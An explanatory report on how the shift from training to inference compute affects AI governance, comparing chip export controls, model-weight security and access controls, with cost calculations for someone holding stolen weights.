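# Controlling AI Model Weights or AI Chips as Training and Inference Costs Shift

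## What training, running and copying a model involve

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models, which are very large neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights file and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Governments that want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, can therefore restrict the chips or the finished model. Restricting the model means guarding its weights and limiting who may use it through the developer's service. The United States has tried both approaches. By December 2026 it had extended its export rules on advanced chips to computing power rented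 from abroad, and had deleted an export control on weights that it never enforced.

How much controls on model weights or chips achieve depends on how computation is divided between training and inference. Training compute is all the arithmetic used to make a model. Inference compute is the arithmetic the finished model needs each time it answers or acts. Engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

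### From pre-training to deployment

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the research centre GovAI, divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and deployment.

In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. The work runs on thousands of chips that must keep combining their results, so developers want them in one data centre with very fast connections. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, or chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's TPUs and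 Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic uses all four types and gets them mainly by renting from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The developer pays for all this before the model has any customers. Assembling the data, staff and computing power for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

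Post-training turns this raw predictor into a useful model. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person, another model or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is inference, so although this stage counts as training, much of its arithmetic is the same as in answering a user. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. Ord estimates that the post-training alone took about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times the training compute above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models.

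Ord uses the term "inference-during-training" for this use of compute, in which a developer runs inference to produce training material for the next model. OpenAI may have made o3 partly in this way, by training it on the output of many runs of the earlier o1.

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the development cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and models that were never released. A competitor could skip much of this work by learning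 from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

To deploy a model, the developer loads its finished weights into the memory of a group of chips. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, doing a new round of arithmetic for each token. Separate copies of the model don't need to exchange data, so inference, unlike pre-training, is easy to spread over many sites. The developer normally pays for the chips and recovers the money by selling subscriptions or charging per token. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue.

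When customers use a model through a cloud company, the split of costs and revenue between the developer and the cloud company varies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing power and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue and its partner paid for the computing. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it pays for every answer but for none of the training.

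### A one-off cost and a cost per answer

A model is trained once, however many people later use it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs for 2024 cost about $500 million. That adds 50 cents to the cost of each answer if the models produce a billion answers, and half a cent if they produce a hundred billion. The chip time per answer does not shrink in the same way, because the chips must do the computation again for every answer. For years, this chip time cost so little that, as Ord notes, the business resembled software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer.

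Reasoning models changed how compute is divided between training and inference. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Before answering, these models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. Each token in that chain takes as much compute as a token of the answer. OpenAI's chart showed o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with both more reinforcement learning and more compute used on each question. The second is inference-at-deployment, extra inference compute used on a user's task to get a better result.

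The cost of running a model varies widely. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and a user can spend heavily on a hard problem and almost nothing on an easy one. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only one hundredth as many tasks at once.

Computing is getting much cheaper, but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps climbing, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also suggest that computing is being used more efficiently. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

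The available figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, spend less on serving models than on developing them. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. These figures come from different kinds of sources, which may not divide spending in the same way. They also classify spending by purpose, so reinforcement learning and synthetic data count as research and development even though the chips are mostly doing inference.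 A rule that hampered only inference would therefore slow the development of new models too.

### A file and a machine

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. A developer can close a customer's account, but nobody can recall a copy, and the developer can't switch off a model running on someone else's chips or see what that person asks it to do. This is one reason the safety report judged misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

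*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish computing power from data, algorithms and trained models as a target for regulation. Computing power is detectable, because training needs buildings full of equipment that use a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can refuse to license the sale of a chip; and quantifiable. Outsiders already count chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

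A chip also serves one job at a time, whereas any number of people can use a file at once. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its stock-market prospectus that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also competitors and could put their own computing needs first.

Counting chips is easier than knowing who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest is spread among many other owners and tenants. Ansari adds that American export rules depend on someone being able to check where a chip ends up after its sale and who is using it, but provide no way to do so.

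### Four routes to a capability

Once one developer has a capability, another actor can get it by four routes. Three kinds of control affect these routes. Chip controls are export rules on advanced AI chips, including rules on renting their computing power from abroad. Weight controls are rules or security measures against the export, theft or publication of model weights. Access controls limit who may use a model through its developer's service.

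| Route | What the actor must supply | Control that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | Chips for experiments and training, data, skilled staff | Chip controls |
| Obtaining weights, by download, theft or transfer | Chips for inference | Weight controls; afterwards, chip controls on how much it can run |
| Using or distilling a model through its developer's service | An account; for distillation, also chips to train the new model | Access controls |
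| Renting computing power | Money, and either weights or the means to train a model | Chip controls, if they cover rental |

Chip controls affect actors most when they train a model from scratch, because pre-training needs many good chips in one place. But they don't need to spend as much as the leader. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024.

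The second route often requires only waiting for open-weight models to catch up. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber skills that closed models had six or seven months earlier. Anyone who holds the weights still needs computing power to run them, and how much depends on the size of the model and the work it must do. Ord argues that theft becomes less attractive as inference costs rise, because the thief still has to pay them.

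A customer of the developer's service needs no advanced chips, because the model runs on the developer's chips. The customer can also save the answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. This gives the customer its own weights, with some of the original model's ability. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax also rents all its research and development compute from cloud companies and trains its own models on it. One company can therefore use three of the routes at the same time, and a government that blocks one may only lead it to rely more on the others.

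Renting matters because the chips never cross a border. Denain and Wu assume that one Nvidia H800 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so a thousand chip-hours would cost $1,500 to $3,000. Renting large amounts of compute at short notice costs more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to compute bought on short-term commitments. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and chip types for billing, so a government could ask them to check who their large customers are. Ansari objects that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others.

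### Four kinds of actor

Actors differ most in scale of use, or how much work they want a model to do. Ansari sorts the adversaries of chip governance into commercial, non-state and nation-state groups. This section splits the commercial group in two, because some companies build models and most only use them.

A small malicious group may want good answers to a few hard questions, for example about making a chemical or biological weapon. It has little money and cannot train a leading model, but it can wait for an open-weight one and run it slowly at a high cost per answer, because it needs so few answers. Ord identifies this as a case where heavier use of inference could increase the danger, since more models could then reach the necessary performance. Some open models already run on a personal computer, and Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available less than a year after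 they appear.

An ordinary company wants cheap, reliable answers all day for work such as customer service or writing software. It subscribes to a developer's service or runs an open-weight model on its own or rented chips. Running costs matter more to it than to the small group. Few governments regard it as a threat, but their rules may determine which models and chips it can buy.

A competing laboratory that wants to build models and sell access to them, such as MiniMax or Z.ai, needs chips for experiments, training and serving customers. It also gains from studying the leading laboratories' models at every step.

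A rival state wants the capability across its economy, armed forces and intelligence services. It can pay for theft on a scale that no company would risk, subsidise its own chip industry and direct its laboratories. But it cannot serve a whole economy from a few machines, and the amount of hardware it needs depends heavily on which model it runs. The memory in AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions.

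## Three views: control chips, control weights and access, or rely on neither

The amount of hardware an actor needs depends on what it wants from a model, so people who worry about different actors want governments to control different things. Those who prioritize controlling chips mostly worry about rival states, above all China. Those who prioritize controlling weights and access worry about thieves and about small groups that need only one good copy of a model. Others doubt both kinds of control, some because they think restrictions push customers and engineers towards China, and some because they expect people to get around any single barrier.

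Few people hold only one of these positions. Anthropic campaigns for both chip controls and limits on access to models. Lennart Heim, a researcher who defends chip controls, has also proposed identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and warns that stolen weights would undermine the chip rules. The dispute is mainly about which control matters most and what a government gives up by imposing it.

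### Chips first

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American models at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and some observers concluded that American export controls on chips had failed. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made the controls more important.

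Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more compute. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If one such improvement halves the cost of training a model of a given quality, a company can train the same model for half the money or spend the original sum on a better one. Amodei says companies choose the better model, and often raise their budgets too, because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. He expected both American and Chinese laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's techniques, which would leave the laboratory with more chips still ahead.

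He argued that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 so quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. At that stage a small budget brings large gains, so any company with a strong pre-trained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected catching up to stop being this easy once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would, he wrote, take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide tens of thousands of chips, but he doubted that they could hide a million. He concluded that export controls would decide whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States. If the United States had them first, its lead might last, because AI systems can help build their successors.

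Amodei also read DeepSeek's reported stock of chips as a sign that the controls were starting to work. It included chips that were still legal to export, chips shipped before a ban and, he believed, some smuggled ones. He reasoned that a company with free access would have bought only the best chips. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules.

The argument is about who leads. Amodei himself says the cost of training a model to any fixed level falls rapidly, so chip controls protect better against a state that wants the best model than against a small group that is content with last year's. Heim, then at the research institute RAND, made the same concession in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from about the end of 2024. He said that any given capability gets easier to obtain over time and that policymakers have to live with that.

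Heim mainly extended the case for chip controls from training to everyday use. Because reasoning models occupy their chips for longer, a country short of chips might train a good model and still be unable to offer it to most of its people. The shortage also affects later models, because a company with fewer users collects less data and earns less to spend on the next round of chips. It can run fewer experiments, and Heim thinks that breakthroughs in efficiency often come from large-scale experiments. Once models do part of the research, a laboratory with ten times the compute has in effect ten times as many AI employees. He warned against expecting quick results, though, because DeepSeek had stocked up before the rules tightened and could stay competitive on those chips for a long time.

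In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala argued that the United States was controlling the wrong property of chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American limits on how fast a chip does arithmetic and exchanges data with other chips. Running a model often depends more on memory. To write each new token, the chip has to read a stored record of all the earlier ones, called the key-value cache. In a long document or chain of reasoning, this record grows until the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A chip with plenty of fast memory can then beat one with much faster arithmetic, and Somala says the H20 outperformed the banned H100 on some of this work.

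Somala also expects a country that can run more reasoning models and research agents to improve its models faster. He therefore argues that the United States should stop H20 sales before China accumulates a large stock, since chips stay useful for inference long after they are too old for leading training runs. That long useful life also supports the critics' case. If older chips and Chinese-made chips run models well, a ban on new sales will take years to have much effect. Somala's description of China's stockpiles, idle data centres and efficient software suggests that China could already run a great deal of inference.

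Distillation looks like another weakness in the case for chip controls, because it spares a laboratory much of the compute. Anthropic disagreed in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it argued that sceptics had mistaken the results of copying for proof that Chinese innovation could defeat the controls, and that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so a chip shortage limits distillation as well as training. In July, however, Amodei wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that distillation needs much less compute than training from scratch and lets China partly evade chip bans. Both statements can be true, but the less compute distillation needs, the less chip controls can limit it.

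Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), contains the company's fullest argument. In response to the worry that scarcity will make Chinese engineers more inventive, Anthropic argues that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in algorithms. It asked the US government to crack down on smuggling, close off foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and deter distillation, and it estimated that action on both chips and distillation might secure a lead of one to two years. The Commerce Department met part of this request in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

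David Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute think tank, made a similar argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June. He said that China has engineers, energy and a government willing to spend, but that compute is likely to decide the contest, and he cited Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that starting with chips is practical because compute is one of the few scarce inputs to AI whose supply chain a few friendly governments can control.

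Anthropic has an interest in this policy because an export ban hampers its Chinese rivals without reducing its own sales, since it sells no chips. Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been the aim. Heim, Somala and Feith have no comparable product to protect, but they come from institutions close to American security policy. RAND does much of its research for the US government, and Somala worked for the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

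### Weights and access first

A lead in chips gives little advantage if someone can copy the weights of the models trained on them. Heim said in the ChinaTalk interview that whoever obtains the weights can reduce or even bypass the need for chips. By contrast, he said, someone who steals the blueprints for chipmaking machines still lacks the experience of the technicians who build and run them. Heim suspected that such unwritten know-how protects AI less.

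RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is about how developers could protect weights. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the report focuses on weights because they bring together everything that is expensive about building a model. This includes the computing power, an enormous body of training data and the research behind the training method. If a company loses one of these, it still has the others to itself, but a thief who gets the weights benefits from all of them.

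People on every side, including Amodei and the companies that campaign for open-weight models, accept that nobody can take back a copy of a model's weights. The holder of a copy can also remove the model's safeguards. This matters most for small groups, because officials who enforce chip controls look for large shipments and large data centres, and a group that wants help with one attack might need neither.

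In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart argued that the leading laboratories cannot yet withstand a determined state. She said they were not on track even to have the option of Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale, which covers defence against the most capable governments. She cited a Google engineer who took hundreds of confidential documents about chip design. Thiergart regards the loss of intellectual property as a smaller harm than what can follow once a model's weights are stolen.

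Protecting a closed model helps only until an equally good open model is available, because a thief then has little reason to steal it. That time can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to selected partners first. The company reports in *2028* that Firefox, which benefited from this early access, then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The delay gives defenders time to patch software, but it may be much too short to prepare for biological weapons. Amodei fears that a capable model could help attackers make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

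American law has barely regulated model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the only export control on them, which the government has since deleted, limited where companies could send the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models and exempted all publicly downloadable models. Few advocates of weight security call for a ban on open models. Amodei opposes one, partly because the proposals discussed in mid-2026 would have applied to American businesses, which are unlikely to carry out attacks. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and acknowledges that China would have to take part.

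In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify their clients, as banks do. Such checks could close the gap that renting leaves in chip controls and alert officials to a sudden advance in someone's AI capabilities. They would also be more selective than a ban on chip sales, because a provider could refuse a suspicious customer and still serve the rest.

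The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) extends the idea to people who buy access to models. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to a list of goods whose export they had agreed to restrict, and vendors responded by opening subsidiaries in countries with looser rules. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, sees the same problem in AI, where a Chinese company that the Pentagon has listed as a security concern can legally buy access to an American model through a subsidiary in Singapore. It recommends that resellers and corporate customers throughout the chain disclose their real owners. It also recommends monitoring individuals, since the staff of a restricted firm can reappear under a new company name.

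Access controls can also help prevent distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that companies cannot stop distillation alone and that the government should help, as a complement to chip controls. IAPS later asked the White House to explicitly address the link between distillation and advanced chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that AI systems are beginning to speed up their own development. A laboratory that distils a leading model may therefore gain a better research tool as well as a better product.

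These measures all have drawbacks. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage notes that companies can hardly defend against distillation without making their products less useful, and that dividing information into compartments leaves fewer people working on each research problem. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that making access a security matter can lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

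Several supporters of these measures stand to gain from them. One contributor to the RAND report, Dan Lahav, worked for Pattern Labs, a security company that laboratories might hire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, and strong action against distillation protects their main product. But these companies would also have to pay for the security and turn away some customers. The think tanks don't sell models or security, though the Atlantic Council's proposal carries over the recommendations of its own project on spyware.

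### Relying on neither

Alvin Wang Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that restriction has not kept the United States ahead. After three years of tightening rules on chips and chipmaking machines, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. They suggest that the rules may have caused this, because companies that could not buy the best hardware had to learn to build cheaper models, which they then gave away. They still consider it reasonable to want to restrict a model with strong hacking abilities and faulty safeguards, since it could help an enemy attack banks or infrastructure.

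Their second argument concerns trust. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone until the department lifted the order. Foreign governments and businesses learned that access to American AI could end suddenly, and Graylin and Rosenwasser think it is sensible for them to look for alternatives. The easiest alternatives to obtain are open models from China, which nobody can switch off. The order also shut out many of the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend.

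As evidence, they point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must already have finished the model, so the order can at most have affected the timing and the marketing. They also cite the narrowing gap. Chinese models did improve after the controls began, but the controls need not have been the reason, and Anthropic attributes the same progress to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation.

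Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world, regulate them at home and cooperate with other countries where interests coincide. They note that China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, so the United States could have binding rules without giving China an advantage. They think that a country benefits from AI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that export controls do nothing about China's strength in batteries, power generation and robotics.

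Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from some of the same facts. The British think tank criticises the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers work through third countries, and developers now improve their models through better algorithms and more efficient inference as well as larger quantities of hardware. Moreover, a smaller model that many people use may be worth more than a larger one that few can afford. Chatham House expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and proposes several layers:

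- compute thresholds that restrict the training of powerful models;
- limits on who may query a model, for what and how much;
- checks on customers who use frontier systems through the cloud.

A company can get around controls on chips, weights or access more easily when only one is in place than when all three are. Allies would have to coordinate these controls, because a customer refused in one country could otherwise go to another.

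Chatham House therefore rejects reliance on either control alone, and its list looks more like Anthropic's programme than like Graylin and Rosenwasser's. It differs from Anthropic mainly in trusting Washington less. Anthropic wants the United States to secure its lead, whereas Chatham House notes that the US government has repeatedly changed its mind about chips and advises middle powers not to entrust their security to AI systems they don't control. American Action Forum takes a position between the camps. It points out that Western controls on technology exports during the Cold War delayed their targets without stopping them, and it expects the same of controls on AI.

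The chip industry makes a more ambitious argument, that foreign dependence on American chips is itself an advantage. Jensen Huang made this argument for years as chief executive of Nvidia. Developers write software for a particular family of chips, and switching takes work. If Chinese companies keep buying American chips, their engineers keep building with American tools, and their money pays for the next generation of American products. If the United States refuses to sell, the orders go to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which use the income to improve and may eventually compete worldwide. Mark Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, makes the general case for spreading a technology so widely that the rest of the world cannot do without it.

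In January 2026, as the US government moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei rejected this reasoning. He questioned whether selling American hardware abroad strengthens American influence, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

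China's response suggests that its government accepts the premise about dependence and intends to avoid becoming dependent. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, even though it outperformed the domestic chips available to them, to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the sales help Chinese companies train models in the short term but don't change China's push to replace American technology. Anthropic adds that China began its large chip subsidies years before the American controls. The industry can still reply that the push would succeed faster if Chinese companies had to buy domestic chips.

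Opposition to weight controls comes largely from the same industry. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories concede that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers find flaws a single company would miss. They also warn that if a few companies controlled all the advanced models, one breach or failure could affect a large part of the economy, and that premature restrictions would drive innovation abroad. Anthropic did not sign (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied that broad access might just as well favour the attackers and that testing should settle the matter.

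Much of the case against controls depends on the supply of open Chinese models, which may not last. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its own models. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories are already keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, a foreign company that leaves an American supplier may have only older open models to use.

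Nvidia has a clear interest because it sells chips to China when allowed and to anyone who wants to run an open model. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, but he was the company's fourth-largest investor, with about 3.6% of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Other signatories sell computers or cloud services, or publish open models themselves. Graylin holds posts at Stanford and the Asia Society, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, runs his own firm, so neither has as direct a stake. Chatham House is based in Britain, which depends on American AI infrastructure and would gain a say under shared controls.

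### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about how AI works and what governments can do, which evidence could change.

Heim says that a stolen model file lets its holder skip the cost of training, but also that serving millions of people takes a great many chips. These statements are consistent only if the amount of use matters as much as the size of the model. If a few machines are enough to do serious harm, chip controls cannot prevent it, and prevention depends on protecting the weights. If a thief needs whole data centres to benefit, a chip shortage limits the damage even after the theft.

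**Whether inference can replace training.** Somala treats inference as a main source of progress, while Heim expects it to supplement pre-training, partly because larger models tend to reason better. If an older open model, given enough time to think, could match the newest closed one, guarding the newest weights would achieve less, and controlling chips suited to inference, such as the H20, would be more important. If the gains from extra thinking soon run out, the lab with the largest training runs keeps its lead, as Amodei argues.

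Amodei believes distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but cannot make them equal. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress before they restrict it. If it contributes a lot, that progress is weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, and better checks on customers could widen the gap. If it contributes little, Chinese engineers did most of the work themselves, and American companies would lose customers to the new checks without slowing their rivals much.

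**What efficient open models prove.** Amodei saw DeepSeek's low costs as an ordinary part of a long decline in costs, and expected American companies to match them soon. Chatham House treats the company as proof that laboratories can adapt to a hardware shortage. Both sides are guessing how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. They also measure success differently. An open model that trails the best by several months supports Amodei's claim that chips decide who leads, but it may still be good enough for the businesses that Graylin and Rosenwasser expect to switch.

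**What governments can enforce.** Amodei's early case for chip controls relied on the difficulty of hiding a million chips. By July 2026 he described smuggling as rampant, and Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad, which requires no smuggling. Customers get around controls on access by opening new accounts as fast as a developer closes the old ones. Controls on weights stop working once a copy is out. Supporters of each measure mostly hope for delay. A delay of several months could greatly help a company repairing its software but make little difference to a state planning for the next decade.

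## How much computing power someone holding a model's weights still needs

Heim's two claims, that a stolen file lets a thief skip the cost of training and that serving millions of people still takes a great many chips, fit into one formula. The total cost of making a model and using it is

T + N × c

where T is the cost of training, N is the number of tasks the user wants done, and c is the cost of running the model on one task. Someone who already holds the weights pays only N × c. The copy therefore saves this share of the total:

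T / (T + N × c)

### What a copy saves

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and costs $1 to run on each task. Both numbers are illustrative, and the first is low for a leading model, since *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a free copy of the weights who runs a million tasks pays $1 million instead of $101 million, a saving of 99%. At ten billion tasks, the running cost is $10 billion and the free copy saves only about 1%. The saving is half at a hundred million tasks, where the running cost equals the training cost.

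Now suppose c rises a hundredfold, to $100 a task, because the model has to write a much longer chain of reasoning to reach a good answer.

| Tasks | Running bill at $1 a task | Share saved | Running bill at $100 a task | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 99.99% | $1 million | 99% |
| 1 million | $1 million | 99% | $100 million | 50% |
| 10 billion | $10 billion | 1% | $1 trillion | 0.01% |

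The user with a million tasks now saves only half. The smallest user, with 10,000 tasks, still saves 99% but must pay $1 million instead of $10,000. The largest user would face a trillion-dollar bill, which nobody would pay, so it would have to give up most of its tasks or use long reasoning only for the few that need it.

The percentages can be misleading because the copy saves $100 million in every row. A state that can steal the file for $5 million still gains $95 million, however much it later spends on chips. Higher running costs only make that gain smaller relative to the project's total cost.

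T also differs between actors because it represents the cheapest other way to get the same ability. OpenAI's final training runs were about a tenth of its spending on research and development compute in 2024, so a thief who would otherwise have to repeat all the research saves far more than the cost of the final run. A follower such as MiniMax, which developed its models for much less, would save less by stealing weights. If an equally good open-weight model already exists, T is close to zero because anyone can download it.

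### Why costlier answers might make weights matter less

Ord has made this argument twice, more cautiously the second time. In his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), he considered a case where the compute used to train frontier models stopped growing while the inference compute used on each task rose a hundredfold. Models would then improve by using more compute each time they ran, and a thief would have to pay for that compute too. The stolen weights would be worth only the cost of training an equivalent model, which Ord noted falls about fourfold a year as training methods and chips improve. A thief who used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models would spend much more on running it than the developer had spent on training it.

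The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. The developer has already paid for pre-training, so everyone who downloads the model gets the resulting abilities without that expense. But when an ability depends on long reasoning, each user must pay for the computation on every task. Ord concluded that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous, and that securing the weights of closed models would matter less.

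In the October 2025 report for GovAI, Ord kept the argument but claimed only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the benefits and risks of open weights. He added an exception for thieves who want high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. If spending more compute on each question improves a model's performance, more models become good enough for such a thief.

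Of two equally capable models, one might cost $10 billion to train and $1 a task to run, while the other costs $100 million to train and $100 a task to run. Stealing the first would save a thief $10 billion in training costs, and stealing the second would save $100 million. The more an industry relies on inference to reach a given ability, the less a thief gains from the weights alone.

But the argument depends on training costs levelling off, and they have been rising over the long run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. A six-year average could hide a recent slowdown, and Ord believes that the growth of pre-training did slow. Still, if developers use much of their inference compute during training, that compute becomes part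 of T, and the finished weights are worth more to a thief.

### The four actors

Ord wrote the exception with small malicious groups in mind, and the formula supports it. Such a group might need answers to a hundred hard questions, which would cost $10,000 at $100 each. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of about $3,000 a task for OpenAI's o3 at its most expensive setting on a set of reasoning puzzles. At that price, a hundred questions would cost $300,000, which is a lot for a small group but tiny compared with the cost of training.

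How much the extra spending helps depends on the task. Ord says that inference scaling helps most when someone can check an answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and that it can also help with tasks that take many steps. A model writing a program to break into a computer can see whether it works and try again within seconds. Testing a recipe for a pathogen takes a laboratory and weeks of work. The exception therefore seems stronger for hacking than for the weapons in Ord's example, although careful reasoning could still help someone plan a long experiment.

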